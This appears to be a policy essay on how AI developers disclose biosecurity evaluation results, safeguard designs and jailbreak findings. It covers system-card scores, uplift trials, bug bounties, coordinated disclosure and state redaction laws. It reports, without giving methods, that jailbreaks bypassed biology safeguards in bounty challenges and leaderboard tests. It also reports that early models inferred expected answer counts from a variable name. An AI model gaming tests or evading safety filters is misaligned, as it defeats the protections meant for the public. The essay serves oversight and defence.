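Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, reported what they describe as the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with this kind of laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One could use the internet but no AI, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants attempted five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used non-pathogenic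 materials and did not form a complete process.

The main outcome was whether participants completed all three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. A later analysis pooling the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

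Here is how the report compares with the Forum's tiers:

| Information | Forum's usual tier | What Hong and colleagues disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Question, field, participants and limitations | Public | Published |
| Models tested | Public, depending on the result | Named, with a note that safety classifiers (filters for dangerous exchanges) were off |
| Findings and analysis | Main findings and method public, fuller interpretation trusted; all may depend on the result | Published in detail, with the statistical plan and code |
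| Detailed methods | Trusted | Published, including the pass mark for each task |
| Threat model | Trusted, depending on the result | A general scenario of a novice working without expert help |
| Enhancements | Trusted, depending on the result | Four hours of general training for participants in using AI |
| Specific weaknesses | Private, depending on the result | None described |
| Private datasets | Private | Chat logs and search histories recorded, but not listed among the available materials |

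Hong and colleagues disclosed more about their trial than the Forum recommends in its tiers. The Forum would keep the detailed methods of uplift studies private or within trusted networks, but anyone can read how the trial's tasks were assessed. The Forum presumably had no strong objection, since it helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board that weighed the risks and authorised publication.

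Publication was easier because the tasks were harmless in themselves and the main result was reassuring. Of these reasons, only the first would have justified publishing the methods whatever the result. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group (roughly 14 people) and 40.4% of the AI group (roughly 31) would complete the central tasks. If that had happened, they could have kept most of the potentially harmful information private under the Forum's brief and published little more than an overall level of risk.

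I would still have wanted the number of participants, the completion rates and the pass marks made public in that case.

 The stage-by-stage results would have been harder to decide about, because they would show defenders and attackers alike where AI helps most.

The published details also show why the headline figures of 5.2% and 6.6%, though accurate, would be much more reassuring on their own than the evidence warrants. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It therefore cannot show that the models gave no help. Hong and colleagues add that newer models and more skilled users might do better, and warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

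### OpenAI's cards

Benchmarks are much quicker to run than laboratory trials, and developers rely heavily on them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes an emerging industry consensus on a core threshold, the point at which a model's biological abilities may call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. Companies still define their own levels and choose which tests to use.

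OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, uses two capability levels. A model reaches "High" if it could meaningfully help novices create known severe threats. It reaches "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process without human intervention. OpenAI tested for the High level with four sets of questions and compared the scores with thresholds based on the performance of human experts.

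| Test | Questions | Threshold | Astra's score | Counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting published laboratory protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting unpublished laboratory protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Tacit knowledge is what people usually learn in the lab or from colleagues and seldom write down. OpenAI treats Astra as High because three of the four adjusted scores exceed their thresholds, though it thinks two of those tests may have become too easy to be informative. It also says further laboratory uplift studies might change its conclusion.

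The last column matters because Astra refuses some of the questions. It scores 63.3% on the tacit-knowledge test, well below the threshold, but counting every refusal as a correct answer raises the score to 90%. If a card gave only the first figure, readers would mistake trained refusals for ignorance. The second figure is a deliberately high estimate, since Astra might have answered some of the refused questions wrongly.

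A later release gives some idea of how generous it is to count refusals as correct. On 30 October OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6 for approved life-science organisations. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that it has the same weights as Astra but refuses fewer questions. It scored 78.3%, or 85% counting refusals as correct, on what seems to be the same 60-question test, listed as "biorisk knowledge" in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026). The gap between the two figures was about 7 points, compared with about 27 for Astra. The shared model's true ability is therefore probably near the 80% threshold, and Astra's 90% was probably too high.

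OpenAI describes the kinds of question in the four tests and the experts who set the standard, but gives no sample question. The Forum asks for one in its public tier, with the hazardous parts removed. OpenAI says that it tried various prompts and forms of scaffolding where relevant, and that its results are a lower bound on what the model can do. It doesn't say in this part of the card how many hours the testers spent.

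OpenAI used four tests of biological design and prediction for the Critical level. Three were new and relied on unpublished experimental data from scientific collaborators. Leaving the data unpublished helps keep the answers out of a model's training data, but it also stops outsiders from repeating the tests. Astra missed all four thresholds. It came closest on a test involving a virus used in gene therapy, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary. It set those for the three new tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

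OpenAI also discloses mistakes. In one of the tests it was retiring, the name of a computer variable had let some early versions of the model work out how many correct answers to expect. According to Infobae, the company also corrected a result from the outside evaluator SecureBio, lowering Astra's score from 61.6% to 59.2%. The original score came from a run with web search turned on, but the comparison models had run without it. Readers could not have detected this error without knowing the test conditions.

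OpenAI's even newer system card for GPT-6.2 continues the move towards private data. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, Turner (2026) quotes the card's description of a test in which the model predicts whether experiments will support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 results that seven academics have not yet shared publicly. Another exploratory test measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out on its own.

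### Anthropic's and Google's cards

According to hugobowne's *Section 2*, an outside summary of part of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's policy of February 2026 put less emphasis on fixed test-score thresholds that rule a dangerous ability in or out, and more on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports that cover its full range of models. An overall assessment can include evidence that no single score captures, but it is harder for outsiders to tell what result would have changed the company's conclusion.

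Some of Anthropic's system cards rely on comparisons with its stronger models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance capabilities beyond Anthropic's most capable model, and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reaches a similar conclusion relative to Claude Fable 5. This avoids repeating an argument with every release, but readers must look up the stronger model's assessment for the underlying evidence. In its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic links to an August risk report that it published with redactions.

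The wording of a threshold can matter as much as the score. The blog post *Claude Opus 4.8*, by thezvi, criticises Anthropic for changing its description of the danger from new biological and chemical weapons. The threshold used to be whether a model could significantly help threat actors. It is now whether a model could do the work of scarce, world-leading specialists, which is a harder test to meet. Part of the complaint is that Anthropic called this a clarification in the model's card but a revision in its own policy document. That complaint is fair, because a reader who was told the change was a clarification would think Anthropic had applied the same standard in earlier cards.

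Google was late to publish safety information about Gemini 2.5 Pro but has since published much more. It launched the model in March 2025 without a safety report, which critics told Fortune (2025) broke promises the company had made to the US government and at an international summit. A detailed model card followed in June. By November 2025, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) separately covered severe risks, including biological ones. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets capability levels for these risks and has a section on disclosure.

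Google produced a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, announced in September 2026. In the post *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi welcomed the length but found many of the scores impossible to interpret, and accused Google of switching between older models in its comparisons so that Argon always came out ahead. These criticisms show that a long report can still omit what readers need to understand a score. However, they concern the whole report, including subjects such as flattery of users, so they do not show that its biology results are misleading.

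### When silence gives away the result

If developers publish reassuring results in detail and hold back alarming ones, readers can infer that a test with missing details is more likely to have had an alarming result. Suppose 20 of every 100 tests have alarming results, and a developer withholds the details of all 20. It also leaves out the details of eight reassuring tests because of commercial secrecy or lack of time. Of the 28 tests with missing details, 20, or 71%, are alarming. A reader who notices a gap can therefore raise the estimated chance of an alarming result from 20% to 71%.

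Readers could infer nothing from the gap if the developer withheld the same details every time. They could infer less if the developer often withheld reassuring results too. If it withheld 40 of the 80 reassuring results along with 20 alarming ones, only a third of the gaps would conceal something alarming. But this extra secrecy would also deprive everyone of useful information.

Developers often announce a model's overall risk level, as OpenAI has done in treating Astra as High, so a missing test score doesn't reveal it. The leak is more serious when a missing score hints at a particular ability. If a company has published scores on the same four tests for several models and then omits one test for a new model, an attacker may guess which ability has improved. The missing score then becomes an attention hazard, while defenders still lack the detail they would need to prepare.

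The Forum's brief does not discuss this problem, and following one argument it reports would make the problem worse. Some experts think that developers should disclose more in every category when they make an "inability safety claim", meaning a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. They argue that publishing the details should carry less risk, because the evaluator has already checked for the ability and not found it. They also argue that outsiders need those details to check the claim, since other people's safety may depend on it.

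The second reason is more convincing. If a developer wrongly concludes that a model is dangerous, the usual result is excessive restriction. If it wrongly concludes that a model is harmless, it may release the model without adequate safeguards. A claim that a model can't do something also depends heavily on how hard the testers tried, and the Forum places that kind of detail in the trusted tier. OpenAI's conclusion that Astra is not Critical is such a claim, so by this argument OpenAI should publish more detail about it than about the conclusion that Astra is High.

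The first reason is weaker because some test details remain hazardous even when the model fails. A full threat model could help an attacker who never uses the tested AI, and a later AI model might succeed at the same tasks. So a negative result justifies disclosing the scores, the model version and how much effort the testers made, but not necessarily every question and scenario.

### Choosing what to report before the test

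Developers can make omissions less revealing by deciding what to report before they know a test's result. For each test, they could commit to publishing the number of questions, the model version, whether safeguards were active, the human comparison and the score. They could also commit to withholding the full threat model and most of the questions whatever the result, so that readers could infer nothing from a missing threat model.

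In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) provide a checklist that could be used to report these tests, developed with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It covers how a test relates to a threat, how testers scored it, how they drew out the model's abilities, how humans performed and how the developer interpreted the results. Where publishing an item would be hazardous, they recommend giving it to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and including a statement from that party in the report. The checklist applies only to benchmarks, and a report could meet every item even if the test was poor. NTI and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI-safety organisation, are also planning a reporting template for international use.

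Tests of AI models can follow the example of medicine, where researchers often register a trial and its main outcome before they start. Hong and colleagues did this and followed medical reporting standards, so readers can see what they changed. For example, they lowered the pass mark for one task after the study ended but before they knew which results belonged to which group. Without that information, a sceptic might reasonably suspect that they had lowered the mark to get a better result.

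Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, also want developers to announce in advance what evidence would indicate a substantially higher level of risk. They do not want this to bind developers, who may learn something during testing that changes how they interpret a score, but it would make later changes visible. The criticism of Anthropic's reworded threshold would be easier to assess if the company had published the standard for that model before testing it.

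Fixing the list in advance may commit a developer to publishing an exact score that is harmless for a weak model but hazardous for a strong one. If the developer then breaks its rule and withholds the score, it signals a worrying result even more clearly than if it had never had a rule. I think developers should therefore make the public items fairly coarse.

Testers could report whether a score is below, near or well above expert level, and give the exact score only to a trusted reviewer. They could also delay publishing the most sensitive items by the same period after every test, even when the result is reassuring. Readers would get less precise information about harmless models, but that seems acceptable if it lets them trust the reports on dangerous ones.

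### Whether the published detail is enough

Critics argue that the cards often provide too little evidence for the claims that companies base on them. McCaslin and colleagues say many cards omit basic information about how testers ran an evaluation and how the results affected the company's judgement. They warn of what can happen when a company controls the evidence about its own product, citing Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. They do not claim that AI developers have done anything similar. In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, a study of eight release documents and companion frameworks from four companies, Samadi likewise observes that the evidence most critical to a decision can remain inside the company.

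Reed and colleagues checked three of the more detailed reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, against the STREAM checklist. Of the 23 criteria they counted, at least one report partly met each of 16, but none met any of the other seven. They found no sample questions, no full description of how testers drew out the models' abilities, and no concrete statement of what evidence would have overturned the conclusions.

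Two examples from Reed and colleagues show how missing context can change what a score seems to mean. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. When they added published scores from human experts, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest, though on one test the humans had faced a harder format. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested no progress, but on a harder version that SecureBio recommended, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

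Developers have several replies, some of which Reed and colleagues anticipate. Sample questions might reveal something sensitive or end up in the training data of later models, which would spoil the test. Details of how testers improved a model's performance might help attackers or competitors. Companies already share more with selected outsiders, including government institutes. And a firm rule about what evidence would change their minds might mislead, because they weigh many kinds of evidence together and the science is still developing.

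These replies justify only some of the gaps. Reporting human scores already in published papers, or the number of times a company ran a test, creates no new hazard. A single redacted question reveals little, and OpenAI published redacted examples in 2024. The concern about attackers is strongest for the methods used to enhance a model. For those, the developer could let an independent reviewer examine the full record and state publicly whether the testers had made a serious effort.

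Reporting seems to be improving. Reed and colleagues had that impression in 2025, and OpenAI's Astra card now gives a threshold for each test and explains where it came from. How OpenAI combines the results is less clear. Astra scored above the threshold on three of the four tests for High, which was enough for that rating, and it was not rated Critical because it passed none of the four Critical tests. OpenAI could say now how it would treat a future model that passed one or two of the Critical tests.

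## Sharing how safeguards are built and where they fail

Whether a dangerous model is safe to release depends on its safeguards, but information about safeguards is hard to share. A developer with a good filter for dangerous biology questions could save other developers months of work by explaining how it works. However, the explanation might help attackers find gaps, and the company may regard the filter as proprietary. If the developer keeps the filter secret, attackers can turn to a competitor's model with weaker safeguards. NTI describes work on guardrails as fragmented and limited to a handful of companies and organisations, so newcomers have few people to learn from.

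### The argument for open design

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Only the key should have to be secret, because an army can change a key quickly but may need years to replace a whole system. Computer security specialists later added that a public design gets more scrutiny. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues likewise write in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that one benefit of openness in AI is that other researchers can detect mistakes.

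The argument works well for encryption because a good cipher's security depends almost entirely on the key. With a modern 128-bit key, an attacker who knows the design still faces about 3.4 × 10^38 possible keys, so a thousand guesses have almost no chance of finding the right one.

An AI safeguard relies on a trained filter or model, rather than a secret key, to recognise dangerous requests. Nobody can prove that it will recognise them all, including ones its developers never thought of. If a filter stops 99.9% of attempts to get around it, and the attempts are independent, someone who makes a thousand has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999^1000). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that perfect resistance is probably not possible at present.

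Hiding the details of an AI safeguard can help, since an attacker may then need more attempts. Limiting the number of attempts is more dependable. If the developer closed the attacker's account after 20 tries, the chance of success would fall to about 2%, though a determined attacker might open more accounts.

Kerckhoffs asked designers to assume that the enemy knows the system, which doesn't require publishing it. AI developers can follow his advice by showing some of their testers exactly how a safeguard works. If the safeguard fails as soon as a tester knows the design, it depended on a secret that a former employee could reveal.

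### Screening DNA against a secret list

Synthesis screening shows how to apply Kerckhoffs's principle more fully. Suppliers need to know which sequences are dangerous, but a complete list would be useful to an attacker. Governments already withhold some entries from the people who screen orders. SecureDNA, a Swiss non-profit foundation, lets suppliers check orders against a list they cannot read.

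SecureDNA uses a secret key to turn each entry on its hazard list into a scrambled code. When an order arrives, the supplier's software cuts it into short pieces and disguises them. Several key holders each apply their share of the key to the disguised pieces. The software then removes the disguise, leaving codes that a central database can compare with its own. If any code matches, part of the order matches the hazard list.

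| Who | What they can see | What they cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| DNA supplier | Its customers' orders, and whether they match | The hazard list |
| Key holders | Disguised pieces of orders | The orders, the list and the results |
| Database operator | Scrambled codes, and which ones match | The sequences in orders that match nothing |
| Experts who compile the list | The list | Customers' orders |

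The key is necessary because many pathogen genomes are public. Without it, anyone who obtained the database could scramble those genomes in the same way and see which codes appeared in it. Because the key is split, no single key holder can do this. SecureDNA can therefore explain its design openly while the key and the list stay secret. The design also lets customers, such as a company developing a new drug, keep their sequences private from everyone except their supplier.

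Some information still gets out because every match reveals something about the list to the supplier, so SecureDNA must control who can use the system and how many checks they can make. The cryptography also cannot show that the list is correct. If the experts leave out a hazard or include a harmless sequence, outsiders will struggle to notice. IBBIS, which holds the Paraphrase Project's restricted data, instead offers its own free screening software, whose code anyone can inspect. Secrecy is easier to justify for list entries that would give an attacker new information than for pathogens already named in textbooks.

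### What to tell whom about a safeguard

People who ask a company to be open about its safeguards may want anything from an assurance that it has some to a working description of how they fail. The right audience depends on which of these they mean:

| Information | Suitable audience |
|---|---|
| A safeguard exists | Everyone |
| General design | Usually everyone, with exact settings and trained filters kept for developers who agree to protect them |
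| Measured performance | Overall results for everyone, with a breakdown by topic for trusted reviewers |
| A specific weakness | The developer first, then others who can reduce the danger |

Announcing that a safeguard exists does little to help an attacker, because anyone who uses the model will soon run into it. The announcement also lets customers and regulators ask how well the safeguard works.

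Anthropic has gone further and published the general design of its filters, called "Constitutional Classifiers". *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* explains that they follow a list of principles about which content to allow. Another developer could build something similar from that idea, but an attacker would still have to find a request that the trained filter misses.

Performance figures need more care, partly because they depend on what testers count as a failure. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) counted a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to bypass its safeguards, as successful if the answer earned at least half the score of an answer from a model without safeguards. An answer that earned 45% of that score would therefore count as a success for the safeguard, although it might still help an attacker. Readers need to know this threshold, and publishing it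 creates little risk.

Publishing how performance varies by topic is riskier, since it could show an attacker where to focus. Comparisons between companies' models raise a similar problem. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, ranks four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Two withstood the tests, and testers broke each of the other two for under $300.

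Attackers can use a public ranking to choose which model to try first. Customers and governments can use it to see which companies have spent too little on protection, which gives low-ranked companies more reason to improve. That pressure probably matters more than the help to attackers when the models are already public and the gap is this large, because attackers can easily find the weak ones themselves. The ranking does less harm if the companies receive the results early enough to respond. FAR.AI also published a minimum standard made up entirely of defences that developers already use, so the lowest-ranked companies have something to copy.

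### From private report to wider release

Computer security specialists call the Paraphrase team's approach coordinated disclosure. Researchers report a weakness privately, wait for a repair, and then release the details. Each step is somewhat harder with an AI model.

A university researcher who finds that a chatbot answers biology questions it ought to refuse should report this privately to the developer, with just enough evidence to reproduce the failure. Testing how much more the model will reveal would create new hazardous material for her to store. If she worries that someone else will publish first and get the credit, a private, time-stamped record could prove when she made the discovery. Wasil and colleagues recommend that AI laboratories store findings in similar repositories.

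The developer then has to decide how serious the weakness is. A cybersecurity dispute in June 2026 shows what can happen without an agreed way to judge this. The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic disabled them for all customers to comply. Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of its concern, but the company understood it to be about a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration and said it exposed only minor, previously known software flaws that other public models could also find.

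Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but some outside experts supported its account. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) traced the concern to findings from Amazon. It reported that the security specialist Alex Stamos thought the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, had seen the findings and said the prompts were meant to support defensive work.

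Anthropic has since restored access to Fable 5. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* calls for a shared standard to help developers decide which jailbreak reports to deal with first and explain the risk consistently to governments. Anthropic is working on one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. According to Quartz (2026), the standard would score a jailbreak on how much ability it unlocks, how widely it works, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon and how easily others could discover it. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum has since proposed a rating system modelled on the standard scores for software flaws.

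These scores would let a company tell a government how serious a weakness is without describing the method. Biology would need its own version, because measuring how much ability a jailbreak unlocks might require a tester to collect dangerous answers. RAND's grid might hide a single extreme score in an average, and the scale should avoid doing the same.

The developer then fixes the weakness and has to check that the fix stops variations on the original method and that the model still answers ordinary biology questions. Anthropic acknowledges that many users already found Fable's safeguards too broad. Other companies may have the same weakness, so the developer should warn them before it publishes anything. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, the Frontier Model Forum arranged for researchers at other companies to be notified, according to its announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind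 Information-Sharing Agreement*.

Waiting is risky because someone else may find the same weakness. If the chance of that were 5% a month, it would be about 14% over three months and 46% over a year. This favors quick repairs and early warnings to other developers, who can't protect their models against a method they haven't heard of.

Once the repair works, the developer can tell more people what happened. It might publish which type of safeguard failed, how long the repair took and whether anyone had misused the weakness. If the exact method of exploiting the weakness might work on other models, the developer can share that method only with specialists.

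### When the deadline arrives without a repair

If a company never repairs the weakness, a promise to wait for the repair could keep it secret forever. Software researchers often set a deadline for this reason. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, normally gives software makers 90 days. The Frontier Model Forum's reporting brief similarly includes a fallback deadline, such as 12 months, for biological weaknesses in AI models.

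The Forum does not say who should receive the information at that point. Elsewhere in the brief, it advises against publishing findings that point to an exploitable weakness until someone has fixed it. The two passages are consistent if the deadline allows the finder to tell more specialists but not the public. This reading is sensible because a fixed date puts pressure on the company, whereas publishing a working method would put the public at risk for the company's delay.

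A 12-month deadline could also pass after the developer has replaced the model, perhaps more than once, without anyone checking whether the new version has the same weakness. OpenAI opened applications for testing GPT-5.5's biological safeguards on 23 April 2026 and set 27 July as the last day of testing, after which only GPT-5.6 would count. It would help to set an earlier date for a progress report and to require the developer to test each successor.

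The hardest case is an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. The developer can fix the next version but not the copies people already have, and the method would still work on those after 12 months. Waiting for a fix or a deadline therefore doesn't make the information safe to release.

A private report is still worthwhile. The developer can stop distributing the faulty version, and companies that host it can add their own filters. Governments and DNA suppliers, if told in general terms what kind of help the model might give, can strengthen defences that do not depend on it. The public needs to know that the safeguards are unreliable, but not how to defeat them. This warning may attract some attackers, but without it people would keep choosing the model, believing it is protected.

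Disclosing a weakness can do little after a model has been openly released, so testers should look for weaknesses beforehand. They should assume that users will try to remove any safeguard, and the developer should decide whether the model would be acceptable without it. Leaving dangerous data out of training may help, although the British AI Security Institute found that such filtering is not necessarily durable.

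### Sharing between companies

Competing companies are wary of exchanging private information because doing so can reveal commercial secrets or break competition law. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to make some sharing possible. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) names the six companies in the pilot as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

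The agreement covers weaknesses in models or their safeguards, attempts to manipulate models or access them without authorisation, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including helping with biological weapons. Recipients may use the information only for nine safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards, testing models and preparing for incidents. This restriction matters because an account of a rival's dangerous capability might also help a recipient build a better product.

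Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that the companies have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, details of security weaknesses and improved safety procedures. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for handling biology questions that have both good and harmful uses. It says the exchange has led to concrete improvements, but it doesn't give figures for how many weaknesses the companies reported or how quickly they fixed them. Such figures would show whether all six companies contribute or some mainly receive information, without revealing any methods.

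Limited membership is a bigger problem. A warning shared with six companies doesn't help secure a seventh company's model, which attackers can use instead. The Frontier Model Forum plans to try sharing with other leading developers. Each new member increases the risk of a leak, so it makes sense to admit companies gradually and give new ones the warnings they can act on before the full collection of jailbreaks. Developers of open-weight models would especially benefit from early warnings, because they can't fix a fault in the copies people have already downloaded.

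Companies could also share this information with governments, but they may share less if an admission could lead to a penalty. The Frontier Model Forum therefore wants to separate voluntary sharing from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority after a defined event, usually because the law requires it. It warns that companies will hold back if joining a sharing scheme automatically triggers a duty to report. This concern is reasonable for near misses and early suspicions, but it does not excuse a company from telling the authorities about a serious incident it has already shared with competitors.

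### Paying people to find weaknesses

Developers also pay outsiders to attack their safeguards and report what they find. These "bug bounties" give people with the right skills a legal way to test a model and a reason to tell the developer first.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions. Accepted applicants receive the questions and free access to a version of the latest model with its current filters. OpenAI has made its biology bounty permanent too. Its *Bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to get answers to all ten of its questions with one method. The April 2026 round had five questions, and in July OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward to $50,000 for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

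Paying mainly for universal jailbreaks directs effort towards the failures that would help an attacker most. It also gives testers less reason to report a method that works on only one kind of question, even an important one. OpenAI says it may give smaller awards for partial success.

The most detailed public results come from a challenge that Anthropic ran from 3 to 10 February 2025 on a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports more than 300,000 chat interactions by 339 participants, who tried to pass eight levels. Four teams succeeded and shared $55,000. One used a universal jailbreak, another a nearly universal one, and the other two needed several methods.

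These numbers show that the filter was hard but not impossible to beat, and they give an attacker almost no help in beating it. They come from an early version under test conditions, so they don't show how well Anthropic's current filters would perform. OpenAI's July announcement gives no results from its earlier rounds. OpenAI could publish the number of participants and successful attempts with just as little risk. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether a bounty went unclaimed because the safeguards were strong or because few people tried.

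The confidentiality terms are strict. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) requires a non-disclosure agreement covering all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Anthropic lets participants say the programme exists and that they took part, but they need its consent to disclose a jailbreak, even after the company has fixed it. Anthropic may publish their submissions.

Keeping a method secret after the weakness is fixed can be justified, because the method may still work on a competitor's model or inspire new methods. But these terms go further than the Forum's advice, and Anthropic's published terms set no end date for the restriction. A participant who believes the company has ignored a serious weakness, or exaggerated how well it fixed one, cannot freely show the evidence to anyone else.

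A company's agreement with participants could require them to keep the methods secret but let them send a copy of their report to a government institute or another independent body with secure storage. If the company had not fixed the weakness by an agreed date, that body could check the evidence and warn other developers.

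## Letting outsiders check evidence that is not published

When a developer removes the hazardous parts of a test report, readers have to trust that the missing material was dangerous and that it supports the published conclusion. Even an honest company has this problem, because another company could redact a report in the same way to hide a poor test.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Its answer is to let outsiders examine the evidence and report their conclusions.

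A developer that withholds parts of a report can at least give a reason for each redaction. A regulator can read the full text, and an auditor can compare what a company did with what it promised. An independent evaluator with access to the model can run its own tests. These checks can't fully replace one another. Someone who reads the unredacted account of a test may confirm that the redactions were honest without noticing that the test was poorly designed. An evaluator is more likely to notice, but may never see the records that explain why the company released the model.

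### What the laws let developers remove

California, New York and Illinois have passed very similar laws on the most powerful general-purpose models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

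California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lets a developer redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe "the character and justification" of each redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted original for five years. New York's RAISE Act amendment (New York State Senate, 2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, repeat this rule almost word for word.

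The European Union relies on a voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with its AI Act. The main differences are in who sees more than the public:

| Rules | What the public gets | Who sees more | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Framework and summaries of risk assessments | State emergency office: confidential summaries of risks from models used inside the company | 1 January 2026 |
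| New York, RAISE Act | The same | An office in the financial services department: the same confidential summaries | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same, plus a summary and redacted copy of a yearly audit | Auditor: unredacted originals. State emergency agency: the same confidential summaries | In force 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| EU code, model documentation | Publication recommended | AI Office: documentation on request | Rules apply from 2 August 2025; enforceable from 2026 for new models and 2027 for existing ones |

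In California and New York, the developer keeps the unredacted original, and the state does not automatically receive a copy. The five-year retention rule preserves the evidence in case someone investigates, but it does not require anyone to examine it.

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described a draft of the state's law that would have required yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law does not require them. An analysis for the California Legislature also lists a change that replaced public disclosure of assessments of internally used models with confidential summaries for the state.

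Confidential reporting solves the freedom-of-information problem that hampered officials during the H5N1 dispute. California exempts both the internal-use summaries and reports of serious incidents from its public records law. The American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) noted the exemption for incident reports. New York and Illinois have similar exemptions. A developer can therefore tell these states about a hazard with less fear that someone will obtain the file through a public records request.

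### The Illinois audit

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the compulsory audit the most significant difference between Illinois and the other two states. Each year, a large developer must hire an outside auditor to check whether it has followed the rules on frameworks, reports and redactions. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result.

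The auditor is entitled to unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the Act. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises, take no notes and keep the contents confidential. These are reasonable precautions for a hazardous biology result. Capitol News Illinois reported that lawmakers added protocols for protecting proprietary information in amendments addressing concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others.

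The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. It also sends the redacted copy to the state emergency agency and the attorney general. If those officials ask for access to the report, the company may still redact it on the usual grounds, so an auditor the company chose and paid can read passages that the attorney general cannot. The Act exempts any unredacted audit report the state holds from public records requests, so its drafters evidently thought the state might obtain one, but the audit provisions give the state no right to one.

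The auditor checks compliance with the redaction rule, so it should judge whether each redaction was necessary. This is the strongest legal check on redactions in the three states. But the auditor checks only compliance, and a company could comply fully with a weak framework. The Act also requires the auditor to have experience with specialists in the safety of frontier models, but it doesn't mention biology. An auditor without a virologist may have to take the company's word that a redacted passage about viruses is dangerous.

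### The European code

The *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu explains that the European code requires companies to keep documentation on each model for at least ten years and to give the latest version to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, when it asks. The code recommends publishing this documentation but does not require it. A company can therefore share a hazardous detail with the regulator without publishing it, although the regulator has to know what to ask for.

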